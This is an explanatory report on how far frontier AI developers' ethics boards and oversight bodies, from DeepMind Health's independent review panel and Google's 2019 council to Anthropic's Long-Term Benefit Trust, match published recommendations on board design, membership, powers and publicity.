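# Which AI ethics board design recommendations frontier developers have adopted

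## What has been recommended, and which bodies are compared

An AI ethics board is a group that a company sets up to promote ethical or safe conduct in its work on artificial intelligence. It may also be called a committee, council, panel or trust. Some boards discuss company policy a few times a year, others review individual products before launch, and a very few can overrule the company. Since 2019, researchers and consultants have published advice on how to design one. In that time, five frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI systems) have each created or kept at least one board: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Microsoft; and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

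An ethics board differs from a board of directors, which legally controls the company. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) explains that directors have ultimate responsibility for running the company, determine its strategic direction and appoint its chief executive. Shareholders can replace the directors, though this is expensive and rare. An ethics board has only the powers somebody gives it. Its decisions are advisory unless a contract, a charter or a law commits the company to following them, in which case they are binding.

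Anthropic and OpenAI both run their businesses as public benefit corporations (PBCs), a US company form whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on the risks and benefits of releasing AI models openly, lists the PBC among the ways to make AI companies more democratic, because a PBC has clearer legal standing to pursue public benefit when this conflicts with shareholders' interests. The paper also notes that the form does not require public involvement. The form alone therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit without giving outsiders a say in that decision.

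### The 2023 design paper

The most detailed advice comes from *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, a 2023 preprint that a journal published in February 2024. They examine how a board's design affects its ability to reduce risks from AI. They focus mainly on harm to large groups of people through accidents or misuse, including unlikely but very severe events, and less on a company's own financial or reputational losses. They divide the design into five questions about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decisions and resources.

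On responsibilities they list six jobs, which a company may combine:

- advising the directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships and fundraising
- overseeing the release of models and the publication of research
- helping to assess particular risks
- reviewing how the company manages risk in general
- interpreting the company's ethics principles
- receiving reports from whistleblowers

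The paper describes the release of a model as one of the most important points for intervention. A board could, for example, write a release strategy. One option is to offer a new model only through an interface that the company controls, so that it can check who its customers are and cut off access. Another is to release a small version first and larger versions only if no meaningful misuse appears, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The paper also acknowledges that if other teams start to rely on the board's risk assessments, they may do their own less thoroughly.

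The legal question is whether the board should be external or internal. The paper defines an external board as a separate legal entity with a contract that governs its relationship to the company. A broader definition, which suits the bodies below better, also includes groups of outsiders with no legal entity. A separate entity can bind the company through the contract and is less affected by the company's internal incentives, but it will probably take longer to learn what is happening inside the company. An internal board consists of employees, who know the people and the culture and get information more easily. But senior management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they argue against something profitable.

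Membership covers who picks the members, how they leave, how many there are, their expertise, their hours and whether they are paid. Most of the existing boards the paper examined had between 10 and 20 members. As a rule of thumb, it recommends more members for boards with more cases.

According to the paper, the rules for how a board makes decisions matter. On a board of ten, a simple majority of all members takes six votes. If the rules count only the members present and seven turn up, four votes are enough. A high threshold or a high quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid vote) makes some decisions impossible to adopt, which biases the board towards inaction. Even if a contract makes its decisions binding, the ethics board cannot compel the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence for the company is liability for breach of contract. A board without legal force can still publish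 its view, or its members can resign and leave the company to deal with the press.

Finally, "resources" covers money, information and access to outside experts. Schuett and colleagues say a board's budget could range from essentially nothing to tens of millions of dollars.

### What the paper prefers, and how firmly

The authors warn that there is "no one-size-fits-all" and that most choices depend on context. They also say that an ethics board has no original role in a company, since it mostly supports, complements or duplicates the work of other structures, and that most of its value depends on its members. A company that departs from the paper has therefore not broken a rule. Still, the paper favors particular options often enough to yield a list of preferences, some much stronger than others.

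Schuett and colleagues are firmest that the company should be able to remove a member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a violation of the board's code of conduct, and never because of the substance of a decision. They are nearly as firm that a board needs several sources of information and has to check them against each other, because management can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, while whistleblowers may make things sound worse than they are. They expect the most objective information to come from internal audit, the company's own checking function, and from outside assurance firms.

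The paper's other preferences are tentative. A formation committee, which chooses the first members, will "often be advisable" because the first appointments can cause a board to fail before it starts work. Indirect funding "seems preferable" because a company that pays its overseers directly can use the money as leverage. The paper cites Meta, which pays several years of funding in advance into a trust that funds its Oversight Board.

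Some of the advice is conditional. A board will be more independent if it appoints its own later members, because otherwise the company can change the board's direction over time. A board that can meet urgently only at the company's request will not respond adequately to an emergency. A board's advice is more likely to have an effect if the board can communicate directly with the company's directors, ideally with their risk committee, but this does little good if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige.

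Legal separation and binding decisions are the two items that would change a company most. The paper argues that boards with these features would probably be more effective than boards without them and would make a more credible commitment to safety, but it does not tell every company to adopt them. If a board's decisions are binding, the paper says, somebody must specify whether the company can override them and under what conditions. One possibility is to let the directors override a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did.

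Schuett and colleagues predicted that few companies would accept an external board, because it is such a strong commitment, and that many would oppose a board with binding powers, because it would reduce the company's own power. They present these as expectations, not as reports of what executives told them. They added that the law might limit how much power a company can hand over. At the time, they knew of one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Meta's platforms.

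### What other proposals add

In 2019, the consultancy Accenture and Northeastern University published *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, a guide by Tiell, Sandler and Basl. It does not recommend a particular form of committee, and it says that no AI ethics committee yet had a record worth copying. It draws instead on committees that review research on people, animals and embryonic stem cells.

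They take from these older committees the idea of including at least one member from outside the organisation who is not constrained by its goals and pressures. They suggest protecting members by banning retaliation or keeping individual votes anonymous. The committee's authority can range from voluntary consultation to the power to halt a product launch until the company has dealt with the problems, though they think stronger powers may suit only sensitive projects. They also want someone to audit the committee itself. Outsiders could observe its meetings, experts could examine its past decisions, or the company could submit test cases to see how it rules. Schuett and colleagues, writing later, leave open the question of how ethics boards should be overseen.

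The analogy between AI committees and research committees is limited. US law requires a committee to approve nearly all research on human subjects before it begins, while a company that voluntarily sets up an AI committee can usually stop following its advice. The stem-cell committees are a better parallel because they grew out of guidelines from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, without a federal mandate.

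The other early source of advice is the failure of Google's external AI council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Google announced the council in 2019 and shut it down just over a week later, after an outcry over its membership. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and write reports with feedback on the company's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. After the shutdown, MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one* collected opinions from fourteen people on what had gone wrong and what Google should do next.

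Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, asked companies to publish their criteria for choosing members and to state exactly what the board is for. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, wanted the council to have authority to reject projects. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the council had only one philosopher and asked for people with professional training in ethics. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of such fast-moving research or products. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, proposed that Google pay affected communities to review what it builds.

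Some people doubted that a better board would solve the problem. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University called for empowering antagonists instead of friendly in-house partnerships, and the writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel standing in the way of the market. These are brief opinions, written soon after the event, and nobody had tested any of the proposals at an AI company. They are useful mainly because they name features a reader can look for.

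Jessica Cussins Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, studied Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI, in 2020. According to Wright's *Research summary* (2020) of her report, Aether had seven working groups and a channel through which any department could raise a concern. The committee sent senior management written reports on these concerns. Newman welcomed the channel and the involvement of executives, but Aether's real impact was, in Wright's words, "still to be seen". VentureBeat's article *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* concludes that ethical leadership has to come from the top and that Aether may not be an ideal model for other organisations.

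Cihon and colleagues reviewed the field a year later and found "mixed success". Their one firm recommendation about membership is that a governance team should be interdisciplinary, with lawyers, ethicists, engineers, data scientists and managers. Their example of success was Axon, a maker of police equipment, which followed its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to law enforcement. But a company that takes its board's advice once may not do so again. In June 2022, nine of the board's eleven members resigned after Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

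They also describe how investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked for a committee of directors to oversee societal risk. The attempt failed, partly because Alphabet's founders hold most of the voting power and did not support it.

The table puts the recommendations together. The last column gives the force with which the source makes each one.

| Part of the design | Recommendation | Source | Force |
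|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Make the board a separate legal entity | Schuett and colleagues | Comparative advantage, with costs |
| Powers | Make decisions binding and state when the company may override them | Schuett and colleagues | Comparative advantage; override terms necessary if decisions bind |
| Powers | Give the board authority to say no to projects | MIT Technology Review | Firm, from one expert |
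| First members | Let a formation committee choose them | Schuett and colleagues | "Often" advisable |
| Later members | Let the board choose them | Schuett and colleagues | Conditional |
| Removal | Allow it only for cause and by a special majority | Schuett and colleagues | Firm |
| Expertise | Mix professions | Cihon and colleagues | Firm |
| Expertise | Include trained ethicists | MIT Technology Review | Firm, from one expert |
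| Independence | Include at least one outsider and protect members from retaliation | Tiell and colleagues | Suggestion |
| Meetings | Let the board call urgent meetings | Schuett and colleagues | Conditional |
| Meetings | Meet more than four times a year | MIT Technology Review | Implied by one expert's criticism |
| Information | Use several independent sources and cross-check them | Schuett and colleagues | Firm |
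| Funding | Pay indirectly and several years ahead | Schuett and colleagues | "Seems preferable" |
| Reporting | Give the board a direct line to the directors | Schuett and colleagues | Conditional |
| Staff access | Open a line for employees' questions to the board | Newman, in Wright's summary | Praise for an existing practice |
| Publicity | Publish the selection criteria and the board's role | MIT Technology Review | Firm, from one expert |
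| Public voice | Pay affected communities to review products | MIT Technology Review | Firm, from one expert |
| Accountability | Audit the board itself | Tiell and colleagues | Firm |

### The bodies compared

The main bodies at the five developers, with the earlier Google and DeepMind boards, are these:

| Company | Body | Year | Internal or external | Advisory or deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
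| DeepMind | Ethics board agreed at its sale to Google | 2014 | Not public | Not public |
| DeepMind | Independent reviewers of its health work | 2016 | External | Advisory |
| Microsoft | Aether | 2017 | Internal | Advisory |
| Google | ATEAC | 2019 | External | Advisory |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI | 2019 | Internal | Compliance work under management |
| Meta | Oversight Board | 2020 | External | Deciding, on content |
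| Google DeepMind | Institutional Review Committee; Responsibility and Safety Council | By 2022; by 2023 | Internal | Review under management |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | 2023 | External | Deciding: elects a majority of directors |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | 2024 | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company | Deciding: can hold back a model release |

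The two newest bodies do not fit neatly into the 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues. Anthropic's trustees choose directors and do not rule on individual products. Schuett and colleagues mention a right to appoint directors only at the end, among possible extensions of their list. OpenAI's committee consists of directors, whereas Schuett and colleagues treat a risk committee of directors as the audience for an ethics board's advice. Both bodies are closer to legal control of the company than a separate board under contract, as described in the paper, would be. Whether this counts against the prediction that companies would refuse binding boards depends on what one wanted the board to decide.

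Four grades describe how far a company has followed a recommendation. *Adopted* means the arrangement is in force and public documents show its main terms. *Adopted in part* means it is in force but covers only some of the recommendation, or only some of the company's products or decisions. *Promised* means the company has publicly committed to the arrangement but has not yet put it into effect. *No public sign* means no public evidence of the arrangement has been found. It may still exist, since companies keep much of this information private. For example, Schuett and colleagues expected most AI companies to have unpublished policies on handling dangerous research findings. The grades do not measure how well an arrangement has worked.

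A high grade also does not show that the advice had any influence. Aether and the Oversight Board existed years before the 2023 paper, which used both as examples. In Meta's case, the researchers plainly borrowed from the company, using the Oversight Board's arrangements to illustrate the formation committee, the board's choice of its own later members and the advance funding. For those items, "adopted" can only mean that the practice matches the advice. Evidence of influence would be, for instance, a company changing its rules after the advice appeared and giving the advice as its reason.

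## Mandate, membership and publicity in the early DeepMind and Google boards

DeepMind and Google set up three ethics boards between 2014 and 2019, before most of the published advice existed. The boards are useful as evidence of what happens when a company does not define or disclose a board's task, members or findings. The companies never said who sat on the 2014 board, and Google closed its 2019 council after about a week. But DeepMind's health unit let a panel of outsiders inspect almost everything and publish what they liked. That panel met several recommendations that later boards did not.

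### The board agreed at DeepMind's sale

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board for its technology. Almost nothing else about the board is public. In *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), the law firm CMS could cite only Wikipedia as evidence that the board existed, and the Wikipedia entry added little except that Google and DeepMind had both declined to name its members. No charter, meeting record or decision seems to have become public since.

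In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had called off negotiations with DeepMind's senior managers over greater independence. The managers had suggested a partial spin-out or a nonprofit-style legal structure, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of the Journal's story. The Journal's unnamed sources said DeepMind's founders did not want a single company to control AI as powerful as what they were researching. After the talks ended, an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

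It is unclear whether this was the board from 2014 or a new one. If Google executives held most of the seats, it was an internal board in Schuett and colleagues' sense, and senior management could have disbanded it.

The managers were also asking for a nonprofit-style structure, which would have changed what DeepMind's owner could order. No ethics board could have done this, because an ethics board advises or restrains a company whose owner stays in charge. DeepMind was already a separate legal entity within Alphabet, but its managers evidently did not think this made them independent.

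The only lesson the 2014 board supports is that outsiders have no reason to trust a company more for having a board if they don't know the board's members, powers or decisions. The board may have blocked dangerous projects or never met, so the case doesn't show that it was weak. The right grade for nearly every recommendation is "no public sign".

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

In February 2016, DeepMind announced its health unit, DeepMind Health, and a panel of nine unpaid reviewers. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. The other members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose all nine, none of whom had worked with him before. In his foreword to the panel's first report, he wrote that he had listed the fields that needed covering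 and then looked for people in them who "could be angry and critical".

DeepMind (2017) later wrote that it had invited the reviewers long before any criticism from regulators or the media. "Long" overstates the gap, since *New Scientist* published its criticism of DeepMind's deal with a London hospital trust in April 2016, about two months after the announcement. The panel first met in June, according to CMS.

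The reviewers had unusual powers. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, although Suleyman admitted that his lawyers "took a little more convincing". According to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), they could talk to the press whenever they wanted, set their own agenda and hire experts at DeepMind's expense without asking for approval. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Huppert said in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind had no say over the report's text and that only confidential patient data was off limits. Suleyman and King (2017) also said, in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, that the panel had full access to the unit's work. Suleyman added that he had written his foreword before reading the report.

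The panel used these powers to commission a security audit. It asked three security firms for quotations and hired First Base Technologies, whose analysts spent two weeks examining DeepMind Health's app, servers, data centre and development process. They found eleven weaknesses, ten of low and one of medium severity, and the panel published their reports. Huppert recalls that when he asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit, it told him it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

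The panel also commissioned its own legal opinion, asked medical royal colleges to suggest doctors who could judge each project, and paid a consultancy to study how easily hospital staff could use the app. The consultancy found that clinicians could not work the screen in surgical gloves. Using these different sources is close to the cross-checking that Schuett and colleagues recommend.

#### The Royal Free data

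The panel's hardest case was DeepMind's deal with the Royal Free, a trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In October and November 2015, the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients covering five years. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to sudden kidney damage. The original agreement was between the trust and Google's UK company. After the *New Scientist* article, DeepMind and the trust replaced it with a more detailed one.

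Under UK data protection law, a data controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a data processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The panel's lawyer, Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve, concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor. He found no evidence that it had broken its contracts with the hospital or breached confidence. The reviewers inferred that any legal problem with the testing was a matter for the Royal Free, whose conduct they had no role in reviewing, and declined to comment further. However, they criticised the original agreement's lack of clarity and passed on their lawyer's view that DeepMind had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its other data.

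Two days before the panel published, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in the UK, ruled that the Royal Free had broken that law by handing over the records. The reviewers later pointed out that the ruling matched their own legal advice about who was responsible.

medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy, said the panel had avoided criticising DeepMind by not looking at what the company had done wrong. The group said a letter from the National Data Guardian, the official who advises on the use of health data, showed that DeepMind had known of a legal problem since December 2016. It also rejected the panel's call for a new way to test software without compromising patients' data, saying that such methods already existed and DeepMind had not used them.

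The critics have a point about scope. The panel was free to consider whether DeepMind should have accepted 1.6 million records to test an app, but it mostly kept to the narrower question of whether DeepMind was legally liable. DeepMind was harder on itself than the panel was. In its response to the Commissioner's ruling, the company said it had underestimated the rules around patient data and had built tools for clinicians without making itself accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong", it wrote. A later audit by the law firm Linklaters supported the panel's answer on the legal question, finding the hospital's use of Streams lawful, though with room for improvement.

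The panel also had less to do with AI than its place in this history suggests. Streams displayed alerts from a standard NHS formula on a phone and did not use AI. DeepMind Health used machine learning in research on eye scans and radiotherapy planning, but Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. The panel therefore shows that outsiders can review a technology company's contracts, security and products, but it is much weaker evidence that part-time outsiders can judge the risks of an advanced AI model.

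#### What changed, and what the panel could not secure

Some of the panel's advice clearly had an effect. The panel asked DeepMind to publish all future contracts with public bodies, and the company published its next two hospital agreements. The panel's usability experts asked for changes to a button that asked clinicians whether they would see a patient, because they thought its yes/no choice was ambiguous. DeepMind replaced it with three options. The panel also complained that DeepMind was doing too little to talk to the public. A year later, an outside expert the panel had commissioned wrote that DeepMind's work in this area had made it a leader in its field. Most boards lack this kind of evidence of influence, in which the advice, the company's reply and the change are all on record.

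In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) tried to become less reactive. It drew up twelve principles that went beyond legal compliance, including ones on reasonable profits, fair competition and the freedom of staff to raise concerns. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year.

The reviewers' main worry by then was the parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind Health had not said how it would eventually make money, and the reviewers could not tell whether its promises would survive a new chief executive or an instruction from Alphabet. They asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself against an order to do something "which it has promised not to do today". They recommended that it look for ways to make its public commitments reliable even where they were not legally binding.

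DeepMind Health replied the same month. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) said the company would share its ideas about the business model once they were further along. He responded to the question of whether its promises were reliable by pointing to its contracts with hospitals, which limited how it could use patient data. But the reviewers had asked about commitments that no contract covered, and he proposed no safeguard for these.

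Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that it was transferring the health unit to Google, which also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said that the panel was too focused on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. That explains why Google might have wanted a different panel, but not why, as Huppert writes, neither Google Health, which took over the app, nor DeepMind's research side adopted an equivalent.

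In April 2019, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing another Wall Street Journal story, reported that panel members had questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google. Google had also reportedly discussed restructuring the panel the year before. Huppert's own retrospective attributes the panel's end to the reorganisation, so it is hard to know how much these disagreements mattered.

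Huppert does confirm that DeepMind Health could not tell the reviewers about matters at Alphabet, or at some other organisations, that required a confidentiality agreement, because they had not signed one. This left the reviewers free to publish, but it also meant they lacked information about Alphabet, which was about to decide their future.

The panel's formal independence had also begun to shrink. In 2017 the reviewers had complained that selection by Suleyman was ad hoc and that one-year terms were too short, and they proposed staggered three-year terms. Under arrangements they agreed in 2018, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but a DeepMind executive would make the final decision. Terms could run to three years, though the initial appointment was still for one. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing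 anything outside the annual report. DeepMind could not block publication, and a right of reply is reasonable, but in the first year the reviewers had been able to speak without giving notice.

The table sets the panel against the recommendations that bear on its task, members and publicity.

| Recommendation | What the panel had | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Make the board a separate legal entity | Outsiders with a pledge, but no legal entity | Adopted in part |
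| Make decisions binding | Recommendations only | No public sign |
| Let a formation committee choose the first members | Suleyman chose them | No public sign |
| Let the board choose later members | The chair helped to nominate them; DeepMind decided | Adopted in part |
| Remove members only for cause | Fixed terms, with no published rule on removal | No public sign |
| Use several independent sources | Its own lawyer, security testers, doctors and usability experts | Adopted |
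| Let the board call urgent meetings | Control of its own timetable | Adopted |
| Publish the selection criteria and the board's role | A public pledge and declarations of interests, and a general account of how Suleyman chose | Adopted in part |
| Pay affected communities to review products | DeepMind gave a group of patients and carers shopping vouchers for their time | Adopted in part |
| Audit the board itself | Published self-criticism, but no outside audit | No public sign |

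The entry on communities describes DeepMind Health's practice, not the panel's. The reviewers objected to the vouchers because they disadvantaged the poorest participants.

The panel's strongest entries are for what it could find out and say, and its weakest are for who controlled its existence. Contemporary praise also focused on its strengths. In a comment for the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society commended the panel's access, its budget and the absence of non-disclosure agreements, and urged other companies handling sensitive data to copy the model. A separate legal entity with money paid in advance might have outlived the transfer to Google, but it would still have needed a new agreement to see anything inside Google Health.

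### Google's 2019 council

Critics of ethics boards usually cite ATEAC, Google's short-lived external council. Google announced its eight members in March 2019. Employees quickly petitioned the company to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her public positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. Google then dissolved the council, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment and that the company would start over and find other ways to get outside opinions.

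Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux (2022) write in *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* that Google's council lasted eight days, and they blame its design. Google planned only four meetings a year and expected members to work for free. It also never made clear which projects the council would monitor, who it would report to or which executives would act on its advice.

The comparison with DeepMind Health makes part of this diagnosis doubtful. The health panel was also meant to meet four times a year, and its members were also unpaid at first. Its task was, if anything, less defined, since DeepMind deliberately left the reviewers to write their own rules. They still produced a substantial report within about a year of their first meeting. They had a single business unit to review, access to its systems, support staff, and the freedom to publish their findings. An open mandate seems workable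 if the members have the means to define it themselves. Google's council had only a promise that its work would inform the company's use of AI.

The council closed before it held any of its planned quarterly meetings, which shows that the choice of first members can destroy a board before it starts. The formation committee in Schuett and colleagues' paper is meant to reduce this risk. The missing mandate probably made things worse. Critics had no powers or projects to discuss, so they focused on the list of names, and a seat on the council looked more like an endorsement by Google than a job. Because the council never met, its closure is not evidence of whether four meetings a year are too few, whether unpaid members work less hard or whether Google would have listened.

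The episode also shows a limit of the advice on removing members. Schuett and colleagues propose allowing removal only for cause. Under that rule, Google could hardly have dropped James for views she held before it appointed her. But Google could still have abolished the whole council, as it did, so the rule offers members little protection if the company can dissolve the board at will.

Candelon and colleagues would give a review board much more power. They want a senior executive, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair it and sign off on every AI project, and they want the committee to have a veto. The board would also publish its recommendations and state whether the company followed them. This would fix the missing reporting line, but it would also put management in charge of the body that reviews management. Adding outside members, as they propose, would only partly offset that. They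 are consultants and a business school professor drawing on their own work with companies, and they cite no AI review board that has succeeded under these rules. In their main example, which mentions no review board, a drugstore chain's top executives stepped in when its software kept recommending store closures in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

### Axon's board

Axon, the police equipment maker that took its ethics board's advice on facial recognition, had avoided the problems that ended Google's council. But in 2022, after the board had worked for three years, nine of its eleven members resigned over taser-equipped drones for schools, which Axon had announced without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues describe the board as effectively discontinued from then on.

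Here the members were known and had a record of being heard, but the board evidently had no effective guarantee that a decision of this kind would reach it before the public heard about it. A board that sees only what management chooses to bring can have an excellent record on those matters and still miss important decisions. This case suggests that a mandate needs to list the decisions a company must bring to the board and when it must bring them.

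The Axon case cannot show that consultation would have stopped the drones, because the board was advisory and Axon could have listened and gone ahead anyway. Axon is also not a frontier developer, and outsiders can object more easily to a weapon for use in schools than to, say, an ambiguous test result on a new model. The resignations do show that members of an advisory board can make a disagreement public by leaving. However, they can do so only once, and the company can then design the replacement board however it likes.

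Axon announced a successor, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, later in 2022. According to Schuett and colleagues, it gives feedback on racial equity and ethics for a limited number of products. A limited list of products is clearer than the mandate Google gave its council, but it can exclude the most important decisions. If a new weapon is not on the list, Axon can announce it without consulting the council or breaking the rules.

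## Who appoints the overseers at Anthropic

Members of an advisory board can resign in protest, as Axon's did, but the company then picks their replacements. Anthropic has tried to give outsiders some control over a more important choice, who sits on its board of directors. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the directors, who can hire and fire the chief executive.

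Whether this makes Anthropic's managers answer to anyone independent depends on who picks the trustees and who could take their power away. The second question became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and gave its founders a special vote.

### The Trust and its stock

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that stockholders' rights to elect, remove and sue directors push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may also weigh the public's interests, but the public cannot remove directors who fail to do so. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes on directors and has no money at stake.

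In most trusts, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people. Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic, also allows purpose trusts, in which trustees hold property to pursue an aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust shares the company's aim of developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. They helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is authoritative on the Trust's terms but not neutral.

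The property in this trust is Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Anthropic's charter gives the holder the right to elect and remove certain directors and to receive advance notice of some major decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Class T stock has no economic rights and no vote on the matters that stockholders generally decide.

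Anthropic's plan to give outsiders a vote on directors predates the 2023 paper by Schuett and colleagues. Anthropic wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021, then spent two years having lawyers look for weaknesses in it. The paper may still have influenced details, but it cannot have prompted the original decision.

Anthropic's directors chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

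- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that works in poor countries
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chair of the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US

Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect new ones. Before each election, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views.

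The Trust could initially elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case. The company said it phased in the Trust's power because it wanted a chance to correct an experimental design, and because it suspected that young companies work best with simple governance and few people to consult. It thought outside checks would matter more as its effects on society grew.

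### How the Trust filled its seats

Under the 2021 plan, the committee would have elected its first director in 2023. The Trust elected Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, in May 2024. Some of the delay is understandable, since Anthropic announced the trustees only in September 2023, and two of the five, Matheny and Christiano, had left before the Trust elected anyone. But neither Anthropic nor the trustees seem to have explained publicly why filling the first seat took so long.

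It is harder to tell whether the later appointments were late, because Anthropic's announcement did not give the dates or fundraising totals that would trigger them. A missing director could mean either that the Trust did not yet have the right to fill the seat or that the trustees had not used that right. The announcement's only firm time limit ended in 2027, four years after the funding round that created Class T stock.

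| Director elected by the Trust | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder of Confluent | May 2024 | May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft | February 2026 | |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | |

Anthropic did not say that the Trust had appointed Liddell. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked this out by elimination, since other stockholders had elected the remaining directors. The writer read the company's charter as it stood before the share sale.

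Narasimhan's arrival brought the board to seven directors, four of them elected by the Trust. The Trust had reached its majority about a year before the deadline, but held it for less than two months. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other stockholders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had chosen.

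The vacancy mattered because, under the charter, the chief executive breaks a tie among the directors, as long as he is a director himself and has no conflict of interest in the vote. For more than four months, management would therefore have won a three-three split on a board where outsiders were supposed to choose the majority. There is no public evidence that such a split occurred. The trustees could have ended the risk by electing someone, and loops urged them to.

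The trustees have also changed. By September 2026 they included Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic had announced on its website. The astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined them a month later (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

These are distinguished people, but few are known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. All four directors it has elected made their names in business, which supports his point. That background may suit a board that supervises a very large company, but it is less suited to the task Anthropic described in 2023, when it gave catastrophic risks from future models as an example of what the Trust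 should make the company's leaders take seriously.

### The founders' share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It gave its new investors very little influence over who runs the company, less than public companies usually give.

In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock that would give Dario Amodei and his six co-founders extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before. An earlier story in The Information, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, cited two unnamed people who said the aim was to protect the founders from pressure by outside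 shareholders.

Founder LLC, a company whose only initial members are the seven founders, owns the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on everything stockholders generally decide, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not elect. Ordinary investors hold Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Business partners hold most of the Class N stock, which generally has no votes. Employees hold Class E stock, which carries votes on only a few matters.

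The founders' 50.1% majority does not shrink when Anthropic issues more stock. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that the company's charter resets the share's weight for each vote. The founders would keep the same majority even if Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares.

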